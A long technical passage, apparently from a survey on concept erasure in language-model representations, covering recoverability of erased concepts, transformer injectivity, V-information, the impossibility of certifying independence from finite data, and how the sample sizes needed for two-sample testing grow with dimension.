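An adversary with unlimited computing power can recover a concept after erasure if the text determines the concept and different texts have different erased representations. In *Bias in Bios*, for example, the pronouns determine gender. If the language model maps each text to a different vector and the eraser maps each vector to a different output, each output corresponds to exactly one text. The adversary can then list every output with its label and look up the concept. R therefore contains as much information about Z as the text does, and the total variation distance between the groups is 1, its maximum, however close together the vectors lie.

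A perfect eraser therefore has to merge texts so that every output comes from biographies of both women and men, in the same proportions as in the whole population.

Deleting directions rarely merges distinct vectors in a finite set. For a two-valued concept, LEACE removes one direction, and two vectors land on the same point only if their difference is an exact multiple of it. The 397,340 biographies form about 79 billion pairs, and all distinct vectors stay distinct unless the difference between some pair is such a multiple. Deleting many more directions need not merge them either. Even projecting onto a single line, chosen at random, keeps any finite set of points distinct with probability one, because the lines that would merge any given pair have probability zero. In the four-point example, dropping a coordinate erases the concept only because the points line up in pairs with opposite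 labels.

Projection brings the points closer together. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, projected the internal vectors of ten language models onto 128 directions and measured the typical distance from a prompt to its nearest neighbour. Projection multiplied this distance by roughly √(k/d), where k is the number of directions kept and d is the length of the vector. For vectors of 768 numbers, that factor is 0.41. These results give an idea of how much separation survives a large reduction in dimension, although the projections were not concept erasers.

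The argument also requires the language model to give different texts different vectors. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with probability one, a decoder-only transformer (the type of model behind GPT) gives every prompt up to the maximum length a different vector at the last position. This holds if the model starts from random weights, trains for a finite number of gradient steps, and is built from real-analytic components, which are smooth in a strong sense.

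The proof uses the fact that the squared distance between two prompts' vectors is a real-analytic function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of volume zero. For any two different prompts, the proof constructs a setting of the weights that gives them different vectors, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore give different prompts different vectors with probability one, and gradient steps cannot map a region of positive volume into the set of weights where two prompts share a vector.

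Nikolaou and colleagues tested six models on 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. The theorem does not cover BERT, which is not a decoder-only model, and it assumes exact arithmetic. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision, or when rounding the internal vectors to 8 bits per number. Rounding to 4 bits produced a few collisions, mostly in deeper layers. Coarse rounding can merge texts, but there is no guarantee that it merges them in the proportions that erasure requires.

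How much work the lookup takes depends on which vectors the adversary has. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words or pieces of words), so there are about 10⁹⁴ possible texts of 20 tokens. An adversary that has the vectors at every position can avoid searching through all of these texts. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first vector, then moves on to the second. This takes at most about a million trials for 20 tokens, and it recovered all 100 test prompts exactly. An adversary that knows the eraser could apply it to each candidate's vector before comparing, so erasure would not stop this search as long as the candidates' erased vectors remained distinct.

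The last vector alone almost certainly identifies the prompt, but how to recover the exact prompt from it efficiently is an open problem. Bell trained a network with 57 million parameters to reconstruct GPT-2 prompts from a single vector. It got 7.8% of the tokens right and reconstructed no complete prompt. A similar network that was given the vectors at all positions reconstructed 94% of the prompts exactly.

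An eraser could also add random noise, so that many texts can produce the same output. Bell tried 1,536 settings of Gaussian noise. None preserved the model's most likely next token at least 50% of the time while keeping the strongest attacker's success rate at or below 50%. However, that attacker was trying to identify the whole prompt, and hiding a single concept may need less noise.

### The conjecture that full erasure is intractable

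*LEACE* conjectures that full erasure is intractable without detailed knowledge of how the data was generated, because erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, X contains Z in encrypted form, which nobody can feasibly decode under standard cryptographic assumptions. If the data-generating process is known, however, it may be possible to break the links between Z and X directly.

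The first step is too strong, because an eraser can succeed without extracting the concept. In the parity example, dropping the last binary digit removes the label without computing it. The step is more convincing when the eraser must make the smallest possible edit. Free-form LEACE, for instance, needs the best prediction of Z from X, which encryption makes infeasible to compute.

Encryption supports a more careful version of the argument. Suppose part of X is an encrypted bit. In one case the bit is Z, and in the other it is a coin toss independent of Z. Without the key, no feasible test on examples and labels can tell the two cases apart, so a feasible method for constructing erasers must treat the encrypted part in essentially the same way in both. Removing that part destroys harmless information in the coin-toss case, while keeping it leaves Z in R in the other. This is the earlier comparison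 between a product label and a coin toss, except that now every feasible statistic agrees, not just the means and covariances.

Each situation still has a good eraser that is easy to run. If the encrypted part contains Z, that part can be deleted, and otherwise X can be left alone. But it is infeasible to find out which eraser to use. The argument also concerns the worst case. It gives no reason to think that BERT hides gender this way, and ordinary probes extract gender from BERT easily.

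It also does not show that the remaining information would do any harm. An adversary with no key and the same computing power as the eraser's designer cannot decrypt the bit either. The danger comes from adversaries with an advantage, such as the key or much more computing power. A neural network might acquire something like a key during training, since its early and late layers learn together. *LEACE* raises the possibility that when a model is trained with erasure built in, the training process might get around the constraint by encoding the concept in a completely nonlinear way. The late layers could then learn to decode the concept even though outside probes fail to detect it.

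### Adversaries with limited computing power

If real adversaries have limits, a guarantee against unlimited ones may ask for too much. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, developed a measure for this situation, predictive V-information. For a class V of predictors that output probabilities, it is the amount by which R improves the best prediction of Z:

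I_V(R → Z) = min over constants b of E[−log b(Z)] − min over f in V of E[−log f(Z | R)]

Here b(Z) and f(Z | R) are the probabilities that the constant guess and the predictor assign to the true value of Z. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, it is zero exactly when R guards Z against that class under cross-entropy. In the eight-integer example, V-information is zero for log-linear models with quadratic scores and one bit for lookup tables.

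Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with RSA encryption. A message and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with any label, because unlimited computation can turn one into the other. But the encrypted version has almost no V-information for a class of ordinary language-processing functions. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same distinction for learned representations, where a highly nonlinear encoding can contain much information that a given predictor cannot use.

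V-information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. If V is not too complex, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for a sample of n examples. But V-information can be low even when a model in V predicts the label with perfect accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues give the example of a model that always assigns slightly more than half the probability to the correct label. At 51%, its predictions are always right but provide only 0.03 bits of information, so V-information can remain low if V lacks a more confident version of that model.

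Processing R can increase V-information, although it can never increase mutual information. For example, decrypting a message increases V-information, as does choosing the highest of four linear scores. An adversary who processes R first may therefore still recover the concept when V-information is zero, unless the combined predictor still belongs to V.

In practice, the class of adversaries has usually been whatever network the designer trained against. Xu and colleagues trained representations to hide a sensitive attribute from one family of neural networks, then attacked them with other families. On three standard fairness datasets, the protection generally held against the family used in training but failed against the others. Kernel-based erasure similarly fails to protect against kernels other than the one it used.

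Cryptographers avoid the problem by choosing a class of adversaries that is closed under composition, such as all polynomial-time computations, so an adversary gains nothing by first processing the data with another computation from the class. A guarantee against this class would be enough for most purposes, even if R still contained Z in encrypted form. But cryptographers support such guarantees by showing that any successful attack would also solve a problem they believe to be hard, such as factoring large numbers. Learned representations come with no comparable problem on which to base a proof, and no collection of trained probes can cover the whole class.

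## Why finite data cannot certify independence without assumptions

Let X be uniform on [0, 1], let Z be its m-th binary digit, and suppose an eraser leaves X unchanged, so that R = X. Anyone who knows m can read Z off R without error, so the total variation (TV) distance between the concept groups is 1. Someone who does not know m has to look for it in labelled examples. If m is at most a million, they can detect the leak with 25 examples by checking whether any of the first million digits matches all 25 labels. If Z were a fair coin toss independent of R, each digit would match all the labels with probability 2⁻²⁵, so the chance of a false alarm would be only about 3%.

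If m can be arbitrarily large, the search is uninformative. In a list of n random numbers, the digits at any one position form a random string of n zeros and ones, and with probability one every possible string appears at infinitely many positions. Some digit therefore matches the labels perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses. This is true for every n, so no fixed number of examples can rule out that Z is a digit of R.

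### Detecting a leak and certifying its absence

A test of independence is a rule that takes a sample of n labelled examples of R and either flags a leak or passes R. The test has level 5% if it flags at most 5% of samples whenever R and Z are independent, whatever their distributions. Its power against a particular leak is the probability that it flags a sample from a representation with that leak.

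A permutation test can easily keep the false-alarm rate at or below a chosen level. It computes a score from the data, such as the kernel measure HSIC or the accuracy of a freshly trained probe, then recomputes the score after each of, say, 99 random shuffles of the labels. If R and Z are independent, the original score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. Flagging a leak when it ranks in the top five therefore gives a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, for any score and any sample size. The test needs examples that were not used to fit the eraser, because an eraser can make the score small on the examples it was fitted to without making it small on others.

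A successful probe also gives a lower limit on the size of the leak. Suppose the two concept groups are equally common and a probe is right on 56% of 10,000 new examples. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average is likely to fall from its expected value, gives 95% confidence that the probe's true accuracy is at least 54.7%. The best adversary is at least as accurate, so TV is at least 0.09 at the same confidence level.

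Certifying erasure requires an upper bound on TV, such as 0.1, from a method that is wrong in at most 5% of samples. One successful adversary is enough to establish a lower bound, but an upper bound of 0.1 has to rule out every way R could reveal Z by more than that, including patterns nobody has thought to look for.

### Every test misses some large leak

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020) proved in *Optimal Rates for Independence Testing via U-Statistic Permutation Tests* that finite data cannot certify independence in general. They measure dependence by D, the mean squared difference between the joint density of R and Z and the density they would have if independent. D is zero exactly when R and Z are independent.

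The theorem starts from a reference probability distribution for R and another for Z, each with a complete list of patterns. A pattern is a function with mean square 1 that is uncorrelated with every other pattern on its list. Each list includes the constant function 1. In the digit example, the reference distributions are the uniform distribution and a fair coin. The pattern for the m-th digit is +1 where that digit is 1 and −1 where it is 0.

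Take any sample size n and any test that flags at most a share α of samples when R and Z follow the reference distributions independently. Choose N pairs of non-constant patterns, one for R and one for Z, and a strength ρ small enough that ρ times the product of any pair stays between −1 and 1. Then for any ε > 0 there is a joint distribution with D = ρ² that the test flags with probability at most

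α + ε + √( α × ((1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1) / N )

If R is continuous, there are infinitely many patterns, so N can be arbitrarily large and the square root can be made arbitrarily close to zero for any fixed n. Therefore, for any test that keeps its level, there is some leak of strength ρ that the test flags hardly more often than it raises false alarms.

The proof uses joint distributions with density 1 + ρ × (pattern of R) × (pattern of Z). The probability that the test flags a sample from one of these distributions equals its false-alarm rate plus a sum of correction terms, one for each non-empty subset of the n examples. Each term is a power of ρ times the correlation between the test's result and the product of the patterns over that subset. Under independence, products from different patterns are uncorrelated, so their squared correlations with the test's result add up to at most α. With N pairs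 of patterns, at least one pair contributes at most α/N to this total, and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to that pair's correction terms gives the bound.

For the digits, Z agrees with the chosen digit with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and TV equals ρ. Let ρ = 0.5, so that an adversary who knows the pattern is right 75% of the time. Let n = 100 and α = 0.05, with 2.5 × 10¹² candidate patterns. Since 1.25¹⁰⁰ is about 4.9 × 10⁹, the square root is about 0.01. For any test, there is then at least one of these leaks that it flags with a probability of only about 0.06.

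Data with 42 binary digits can contain that many patterns, because the parity of any selection of digits also counts as a pattern. There are more than 4 × 10¹² such parities. Two numbers stored in standard 32-bit precision together have more than 42 significant binary digits, so the finite precision of computers does not remove the problem. More data does help if the number of patterns stays fixed. The bound rises to 0.33 at n = 130, and at n = 150 it exceeds 1 and is useless. But 17 more digits are enough to cancel the effect of 50 more examples.

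These leaks are hard to find only because the auditor does not know which pattern to look for. The second half of the theorem states that each such leak has a valid permutation test that finds it with any desired probability once n exceeds a constant divided by ρ². If the pattern is known and ρ = 0.5, an auditor can count how many of 100 labels agree with it and flag a leak at 59 or more. This test raises a false alarm about 4% of the time and misses the leak less than 0.1% of the time. No single test is the most powerful against all of these leaks, because the best test is different for each one.

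Berrett and colleagues also simulated a family of smooth leaks, with joint density 1 + sin(2πωx) sin(2πωy) on the unit square. D is 1/4 for every whole number ω, and the mutual information is also constant in ω. Their test checks for waves up to a chosen frequency M. It detected the leak extremely well for ω below M, but for ω above M it flagged the leak no more often than its false-alarm rate. Raising M lets the test detect faster waves but somewhat reduces its power against slower ones.

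### What this means for a certificate of erasure

With the figures above, a procedure that certifies a perfectly erased representation 95% of the time also certifies some representation with a TV of 0.5 about 94% of the time. If the number of patterns is unlimited, that rate can be made arbitrarily close to 95%.

The same argument works in reverse. If a procedure certifies leaking representations at most 5% of the time, it also certifies a perfectly erased one at most 5% of the time, which is no better than certifying at random with 5% probability. Similarly, suppose a method computes an upper bound on TV that is correct in at least 95% of samples, whatever the distribution. When Z is one of the digits, TV is 1, so the method can give a bound below 1 in at most 5% of samples. The same is then true for a perfectly erased representation. In the remaining samples, the bound is 1, which is uninformative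 because TV never exceeds 1.

Unlabelled data do not help, because R is uniform and Z is a fair coin in every case the theorem compares. An auditor could know both marginal distributions exactly and still be unable to tell whether R and Z are related.

Like the encryption argument, this result concerns worst cases, and the danger again comes from adversaries with an advantage, here more examples or a hint about the pattern. But it still means that confidence in an erasure requires knowledge of how the representation arose, because a sample alone is not enough.

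### No reliable estimate of the Bayes error

Estimating the Bayes error directly, instead of testing, also gives no guarantee without assumptions. For two equally common groups, the Bayes error equals (1 − TV)/2. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi proved in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* that for every sample size and every estimator, there is a distribution on which the estimate is off by almost 1/4 on average.

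Their proof uses only integers. Let R be uniform on the integers from 1 to K. Either the labels are coin tosses, so that the Bayes error is 1/2, or each integer has a fixed label, so that the Bayes error is 0. Only a repeated integer could show whether labels are fixed, so if all n sampled integers are different, the data look the same in both cases. Any estimate of the Bayes error is then badly wrong in at least one of them. With n = 100 and K = 1,000,000, all the integers differ in 99.5% of samples.

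The Bayes error for a two-valued concept is always between 0 and 1/2, so an estimator that ignores the data and always outputs 1/4 is never off by more than 1/4. In the worst case, no estimator does appreciably better.

The same construction shows why a failed probe is weak evidence of independence. Suppose each of K integers has its own fixed label and an adversary trains on n examples. The adversary can only guess the labels of integers it has not seen. Devroye and colleagues use this to show that, for some labelling, its average error is at least ½(1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 100 million examples and K = 10¹⁰, this lower bound is 49.5%, although a complete lookup table would make no errors.

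Some estimators converge to the Bayes error for every distribution. For example, one can train a classifier whose error is known to approach the best possible error as the data grow, and measure its error rate on new examples. But the convergence can be arbitrarily slow. Devroye and colleagues show that for any training method, and any sequence of positive numbers that starts at 1/16 or below and decreases to zero, there is a distribution with a Bayes error of zero for which the method's average error stays above that sequence at every sample size. *Lower Bounds for Bayes Error Estimation* (Antos, Devroye and Györfi, 1999) is the usual reference for the corresponding fact about estimators, that no rate of convergence holds for all distributions. For numerical concepts such as age, *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) reports similarly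 that no estimate of the lowest achievable mean squared error converges rapidly for all distributions.

Assuming that the probability of Z changes only gradually with R avoids this problem. *Two-Sided Exponential Concentration Bounds for Bayes Error Rate and Shannon Entropy* (2013) obtains a rate on this condition, although the amount of data needed under such assumptions can grow very quickly with the number of dimensions. The assumption must include a numerical limit on how fast the probability changes, because a function can be smooth and still oscillate arbitrarily fast. Devroye and colleagues point out that one cannot tell from the data whether such a condition holds.

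### Pointwise and uniform guarantees

A test can still find any particular leak with enough data. *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable* (Sutherland, 2026) proves that, for practically any kind of data, some sequence of tests keeps its level at every sample size and makes only finitely many mistakes as the sample grows.

The test is a permutation test based on HSIC that uses the level α/n² instead of α at sample size n. For α = 0.05, the expected number of false alarms over all sample sizes is at most about 0.08, so false alarms eventually stop for good. If R leaks, HSIC computed from the sample converges to a positive value. The threshold from the shuffled labels shrinks roughly in proportion to (log n)/n, so HSIC eventually stays above it.

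The number of examples this takes depends on the leak. Suppose Z is again the m-th binary digit of R, and the test uses a Gaussian kernel of fixed width. HSIC falls by a factor of about four with each further digit, so the number of examples needed roughly quadruples. Finding the twentieth digit takes about a million times as much data as finding the tenth. The earlier search through a million digits needed only 25 examples, but it can detect a leak only when Z is one of the binary digits of R.

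The HSIC test thus has a pointwise guarantee, meaning that for every leak there is a sample size at which the test will probably find it. A certificate needs a uniform guarantee, a single sample size at which the test will probably find any leak above the threshold. The theorem of Berrett and colleagues rules this out for continuous representations, although it is possible for representations with few possible values. If R passes the HSIC test on a million examples, it may still have a leak that takes ten million to find. The test eventually stops making mistakes as the sample grows, but nobody can tell when it has.

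### Erasure conditional on another variable

Designers sometimes relax full independence and require only that R and Z be independent given some permitted variable Y, such as years of experience. Among people with the same value of Y, R then has the same distribution in both concept groups, so R can reveal gender only to the extent that Y does.

If Y is continuous, even controlling false alarms is hard. A permutation test would have to swap labels between people with exactly the same Y, but no two people in the sample have the same value. Swapping labels between people with similar Y values changes how Z relates to Y, which can cause false alarms.

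Let Y be uniform on [0, 1], and suppose R and Z both equal the result of a coin toss independent of Y. R then reveals Z completely, while Y reveals nothing about Z, so the requirement is violated. Suppose instead that R and Z both equal the m-th binary digit of Y. Y already determines Z, so R adds nothing and the requirement is met. In both cases R and Z always agree, and if m is large, neither appears related to Y. As m grows, the probability that a given test flags the shared digit approaches the probability that it flags the shared coin toss. A test that flags the shared digit at most 5% of the time for every m can therefore flag the coin toss, a complete leak, at most 5% of the time.

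Shah and Peters (2019) proved in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* that if a test at sample size n has a false-alarm rate of at most α for all distributions with a density under which R and Z are independent given Y, then it also flags each dependent distribution with probability at most α. This holds even if the data are assumed to be bounded, and also when Z is a label such as gender, as long as Y is continuous. Roughly, one can shift each value of Y very slightly so that its later digits record Z. Y then determines Z, which makes R and Z independent given Y, but the data look almost the same as before.

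Without Y, a valid test finds some leaks and misses others, but with Y, it has no real power against any leak. This is because the event that distinguishes the leaking distribution from the harmless one changes with m, and a fixed test cannot check all of these events. The distributions themselves are not nearly identical. The coin toss and the shared digit are at a TV distance of 1/2 for every m, since someone who knew m could check whether R matches that digit. Shah and Peters also construct a dependent distribution at a distance of at least 1/24 from every conditionally independent one.

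Useful tests therefore have to assume something about how R and Z depend on Y. Shah and Peters propose predicting R and Z from Y by regression and testing whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated. The main condition is that the product of the two regressions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n. Their test measures only covariance, so it would miss the leak in the four-point example.

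### Weaker control of false alarms

Shah and Peters' theorem applies to tests with strict control of false alarms, which many tests in everyday use do not have. The difference between pointwise and uniform guarantees matters here too, this time for the level of a test:

- Uniform level α: as n grows, the highest false-alarm rate over all conditionally independent distributions falls to α or below.
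- Pointwise level α: for each conditionally independent distribution taken separately, the false-alarm rate falls to α or below.

If a test has only a pointwise level, then at every sample size there can be some harmless distribution that it flags more than half the time. Statisticians often accept this, and Sutherland gives the example of the t-test, the textbook test of whether an average is zero. For distributions with finite variance, the t-test has a pointwise level and eventually detects any average other than zero. But Bahadur and Savage proved in 1956 that a test with a uniform level has no real power for the same problem.

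This left open whether a test of conditional independence could, like the t-test, have a pointwise level and eventually detect every leak. Two earlier published arguments that such tests exist both contained errors. Sutherland proved that no such test exists. For any sequence of tests with pointwise level α and any ε > 0, there is a fixed leaking distribution that the tests flag with probability at most α + ε in the limit. This still holds if all densities have a common upper bound, or if the leaking distributions have smooth densities.

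The proof assumes that the tests detect every leak, then constructs a distribution with no leak on which they fail. It divides the range of Y into infinitely many slices. In the first slice, R and Z start out dependent, so the test probably flags the data at some sample size. The proof then replaces the distribution in that slice with one where R and Z are independent given Y, but which oscillates so fast with Y that the test flags it almost as often at that sample size. It repeats this slice by slice, with a larger sample size each time. Each new slice has so little probability that it hardly affects the results at earlier sample sizes. In the final distribution, R and Z are independent given Y, but the test raises a false alarm with probability close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes.

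Relaxing the level does gain something. Sutherland constructs a measure of conditional dependence, Δ, which is zero exactly under conditional independence and which one can estimate from data for any distribution. After choosing a threshold δ, one can build a test whose probability of flagging approaches

α + (1 − α) × min(1, Δ/δ)

The test eventually finds every leak with Δ at or above δ and has some power against smaller ones. With α = 0.05, it flags a leak one tenth as large as the threshold about 14.5% of the time, however large the sample. Lowering δ as the sample grows would eventually catch every leak, but for some harmless distribution, the probability of a false alarm would then approach 1 along an infinite sequence of sample sizes. The guarantee also remains pointwise, because no single sample size is large enough for all leaks above δ.

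### When the conditioning variable is a class label

These difficulties disappear if Y takes discrete values, as a profession does. One can then split the data by profession and run an ordinary permutation test within each group. Sutherland proves that this works even when Y has infinitely many possible values. The test assigns half the permitted false-alarm rate to the first value that appears in the data, a quarter to the second, and so on. Its overall false-alarm rate stays within the permitted limit at every sample size, and with enough data it detects any fixed leak.

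In *Bias in Bios*, an auditor could test the biographies in each of the 28 occupations at a level of 0.05/28, or about 0.18%, to keep the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5%. The test for rappers would use only 1,406 biographies. Passing all 28 tests would still not certify erasure, because the theorem of Berrett and colleagues applies within each occupation.

If an auditor sorts a continuous variable into bands and treats each band as a class label, the test can detect dependence that the banding itself created. Suppose the bands each cover five years of experience. If women in a band have slightly less experience than men on average, and R reflects experience, then R and Z are dependent within the band even if they are independent given the exact number of years. With enough data, the test will flag this harmless dependence. Narrower bands weaken the dependence, but how narrow they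 must be depends on how quickly the distributions of R and Z change with experience, and the auditor has to assume a limit on that rate.

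## How the data needed grows with dimension

The leaks that no test can detect at a given sample size oscillate arbitrarily fast. If the density of R can change only gradually, such leaks cannot occur, and a large enough sample can rule out every leak above a chosen size. The required sample size depends on how quickly the density can change and in how many dimensions.

### Comparing two smooth distributions

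Statisticians describe smoothness by a number s and a constant L. For s = 1, a density changes by at most L per unit of distance. For s = 2, its gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and for larger whole numbers s, the same limit applies to its derivatives of order s − 1. A smooth leak can still take the form of a ripple in the density, but narrow ripples must be shallow, because a ripple of width w can be at most about Lwˢ high.

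For a two-valued concept, testing independence means comparing two samples, one from each group. Kim, Lee and Lei (2018), in *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression*, derive this from Bayes' theorem. If f₀ and f₁ are the densities of R in the two groups and p is the share of people with Z = 1, then

P(Z = 1 | R = x) = p f₁(x) / (p f₁(x) + (1 − p) f₀(x))

This probability equals p at every x if and only if f₀ = f₁. An auditor can therefore either compare the densities directly or train a probe and check whether its predicted probabilities differ from p.

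Kim and Lee's group recommends using the probe's probabilities rather than its accuracy, because rounding each probability to a yes or no discards information. In their simulations with 100 examples per group, a test based on a linear classifier's probabilities had about the same power as Hotelling's test, which is optimal for detecting a shift in the mean. Tests based on the same classifier's accuracy had less power.

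### The minimax rate

The usual measure of difficulty is the smallest difference Δ at which some test can reliably detect every smooth difference of at least that size. Here Δ is the L² distance, the square root of the integral of (f₁ − f₀)². Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, found how it shrinks with the number of examples per group, n, for densities on the unit cube in d dimensions:

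Δ ≈ n^(−2s/(4s+d))

If Δ is below a certain multiple of this value, the worst-case false-alarm and miss rates of any test add up to at least 1/2. If Δ is above a larger multiple, a chi-squared test can make both rates small.

The chi-squared test divides the cube into K equal bins and adds up the squared differences between the two groups' counts. A ripple of relative height h changes each count by about hn/K, which adds about h²n²/K to the sum. The sum fluctuates by about n/√K by chance, so the test detects the ripple once h² exceeds √K/n. Using more bins raises this threshold, but bins that are too wide average out narrow ripples. With κ bins along each side, K is κᵈ, and a ripple as wide as a bin can be about κ⁻ˢ high. Setting h to κ⁻ˢ at the threshold gives the rate above.

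To show that no test does better, Arias-Castro and his co-authors start from a uniform density and add a small ripple with a random sign in each bin. An adversary who knows the signs can use them to predict Z, but an auditor would have to consider 2ᴷ combinations. The ripples are a smooth version of the unknown patterns that Berrett and colleagues used.

On the unit cube, Δ is at least twice the total variation (TV) distance, so every leak with a TV of 0.05 or more has a Δ of at least 0.1. *Local Goodness-of-Fit Testing for Hölder-Continuous Densities* (Chhor and Carpentier, 2021) reports that, for comparisons with a known uniform density, measuring the difference by TV instead doesn't change the exponent. It also shows that the rate can be different on unbounded domains, particularly for heavy-tailed distributions.

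Li and Yuan (2019) proved in *On the Optimality of Gaussian Kernel Based Nonparametric Tests against Smooth Alternatives* that tests with a Gaussian kernel, including independence tests based on HSIC, reach the same rate. Their result covers densities on all of d-dimensional space but requires a fixed bound on a Sobolev norm, which measures the size of a density and its derivatives up to order s. The kernel's width must shrink in proportion to n^(−2/(d+4s)), because a kernel of fixed width blurs fine ripples. For a numerical concept such as age, the concept's dimension is added to d, as in the rate that *Cheap Permutation Testing* (2025) gives for independence tests.

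### What the exponent means in numbers

Solving the rate for n gives

n ≈ Δ^(−(d+4s)/(2s))

The table applies this to Δ = 0.1, ignoring constants.

| Dimension d | Smoothness s | Exponent | Examples for Δ = 0.1 | Increase in n if Δ halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 180 | 5-fold |
| 10 | 2 | 4.5 | 32,000 | 23-fold |
| 768 | 192 | 4 | 10,000 | 16-fold |
| 768 | 2 | 194 | 10¹⁹⁴ | 10⁵⁸-fold |

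The constants can be enormous. In the bounds that Chhor and Carpentier quote for s = 1, n is proportional to L^(d/2), so halving L in 768 dimensions divides the required sample by more than 10¹¹⁵. The last column is more reliable because the constants cancel when comparing two values of Δ.

If s = 2 and we ignore constants, the 397,340 biographies in *Bias in Bios* would be enough for about 14 dimensions at Δ = 0.1. Erasure in 768 dimensions may still be feasible if the density is smooth enough, because the exponent is 4 whenever s is a quarter of d.

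For BERT's 768 dimensions, that means s = 192, which requires bounds on derivatives of very high order. A designer could make R's density infinitely smooth by adding Gaussian noise to R. But if the noise is small, the derivatives can be huge, and the difficulty is then in the constant rather than the exponent.

For text, the smoothness assumption cannot be strictly true. There are only finitely many texts up to a given length, so without added noise R takes finitely many values and has no density. Assuming smoothness therefore means ignoring adversaries that look up individual texts.

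Li and Yuan also built a test for unknown s, which tries many kernel widths and takes the largest standardized score. It reaches nearly the optimal rate for all s of at least d/4, with n replaced by n/log log n. For BERT vectors, this covers only densities with s of 192 or more. Arias-Castro's group runs the chi-squared test with several bin sizes. This covers every s, but the smallest difference the test is guaranteed to detect is larger by a factor of about √(log n).

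### Data near a low-dimensional surface

A vector with 768 coordinates may depend on far fewer quantities. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (Cheng and Xie, 2021) gives the example of a handwritten 8 rotated by different angles. Each image may have thousands of pixels, but the angle determines them all, so the images lie on a curve. The intrinsic dimension of a curve or surface is the number of quantities needed to locate a point on it, which is 1 in this example.

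Arias-Castro and colleagues show that if both groups have smooth densities on the same surface, the intrinsic dimension replaces d in the minimax rate. With an intrinsic dimension of 10 and s = 2, the estimate for Δ = 0.1 is 32,000 examples, even if R has 768 coordinates.

Cheng and Xie prove a weaker guarantee for kernel tests when s is at most 2. Their rate applies to Δ² rather than Δ, which doubles the exponent and raises the estimate from 32,000 to a billion. The guarantee is probably pessimistic, because their proof allows for chance fluctuations of order 1/√n, but they expect only 1/n when the groups are identical. The guarantee also holds if the data lie slightly off the surface, as long as the noise in each coordinate is small compared with the kernel's width divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. *A Manifold Two-Sample Test Study* (2022) likewise finds that the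 power of a neural-network test depends on the intrinsic dimension.

The assumption that both groups lie on the same surface is a strong one for erasure. If women's and men's biographies lie on two separate surfaces, an adversary who knows the surfaces can tell the biographies apart perfectly, however close the surfaces are. Arias-Castro and colleagues treat the case of separate surfaces as a different problem and suspect that it needs specialized tests.

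The intrinsic dimension is usually unknown. Arias-Castro and colleagues say their test, which uses several bin sizes, adapts to it, but they leave the proof as an exercise. In the form they give, the number of bins along each side is at most n^(2/d), where d is the full dimension. For d = 768, this allows two bins per side only if n is at least 2³⁸⁴, so the test would need a different range of bin sizes.

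Probes can adapt more easily to the data's intrinsic dimension. Under suitable conditions, the error of a nearest-neighbour probe, which predicts Z from the most similar examples, depends on this dimension. Kim and colleagues use this result to bound the power of tests based on such probes. When the intrinsic dimension is unknown, they run several tests and correct for multiple testing.

Their guarantee requires enough data to learn P(Z = 1 | R = x), which is harder than detecting that it is not constant. For s = 1 and an intrinsic dimension of 10, detecting a typical departure of 0.1 from the base rate takes about 10¹² examples at the rate for learning this function, but about 10⁷ at the minimax rate for detection with Δ = 0.1.

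A test can also lose power if its probes are too simple. *Density estimation using the perceptron* (2023) studies a statistic based on linear threshold rules. In principle, such rules can distinguish any two different distributions, because two distributions that give the same probability to every half-space are identical (the Cramér–Wold theorem). But this statistic needs at least about Δ^(−(2s+d+1)/s) examples in the worst case. For d = 10, s = 2 and Δ = 0.1, that is about 30 million, compared with 32,000 for the chi-squared test.

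### How to estimate HSIC

For a two-valued concept, the trace formula for HSIC becomes simpler. If the label kernel is 1 for two examples from the same group and 0 otherwise, it reduces to

HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

where MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, uses the kernel's similarity scores to measure the difference between the two groups:

MMD² = average similarity within group 0 + average similarity within group 1 − 2 × average similarity between the groups

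If the groups have the same distribution, the three averages are equal apart from chance. Under a Gaussian kernel, each example's similarity to itself is 1, so pairing examples with themselves inflates the estimate by an amount of order 1/n. Leaving out these pairs removes the bias. The bias makes little difference to a permutation test, because it stays the same when the labels are shuffled. A related statistic, distance covariance, uses distances between examples instead of similarities.

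### Accurate estimates and weak tests

The error in estimating MMD² is of order 1/√n in every dimension, but MMD² itself can shrink towards zero as the dimension grows. An estimate can therefore be accurate and still fail to distinguish a leak from chance. Some researchers concluded from the error rate that kernel tests work well in high dimensions, but *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) showed that this doesn't follow.

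They also explained why earlier simulations had disagreed. Suppose one group has the standard normal distribution in d dimensions and the other differs only in its mean. If the mean shifts by 1 in every coordinate, each additional dimension adds evidence, and the power of the test hardly falls as d grows. If only the first coordinate shifts, the power drops quickly.

Reddi and colleagues propose comparing dimensions using "fair alternatives". In a two-sample problem, these have a constant Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how hard it is to tell two distributions apart, as the dimension grows. In an independence problem, they have constant mutual information. Shifting one coordinate gives a KL divergence of 1/2 regardless of the dimension, while shifting all d coordinates gives d/2.

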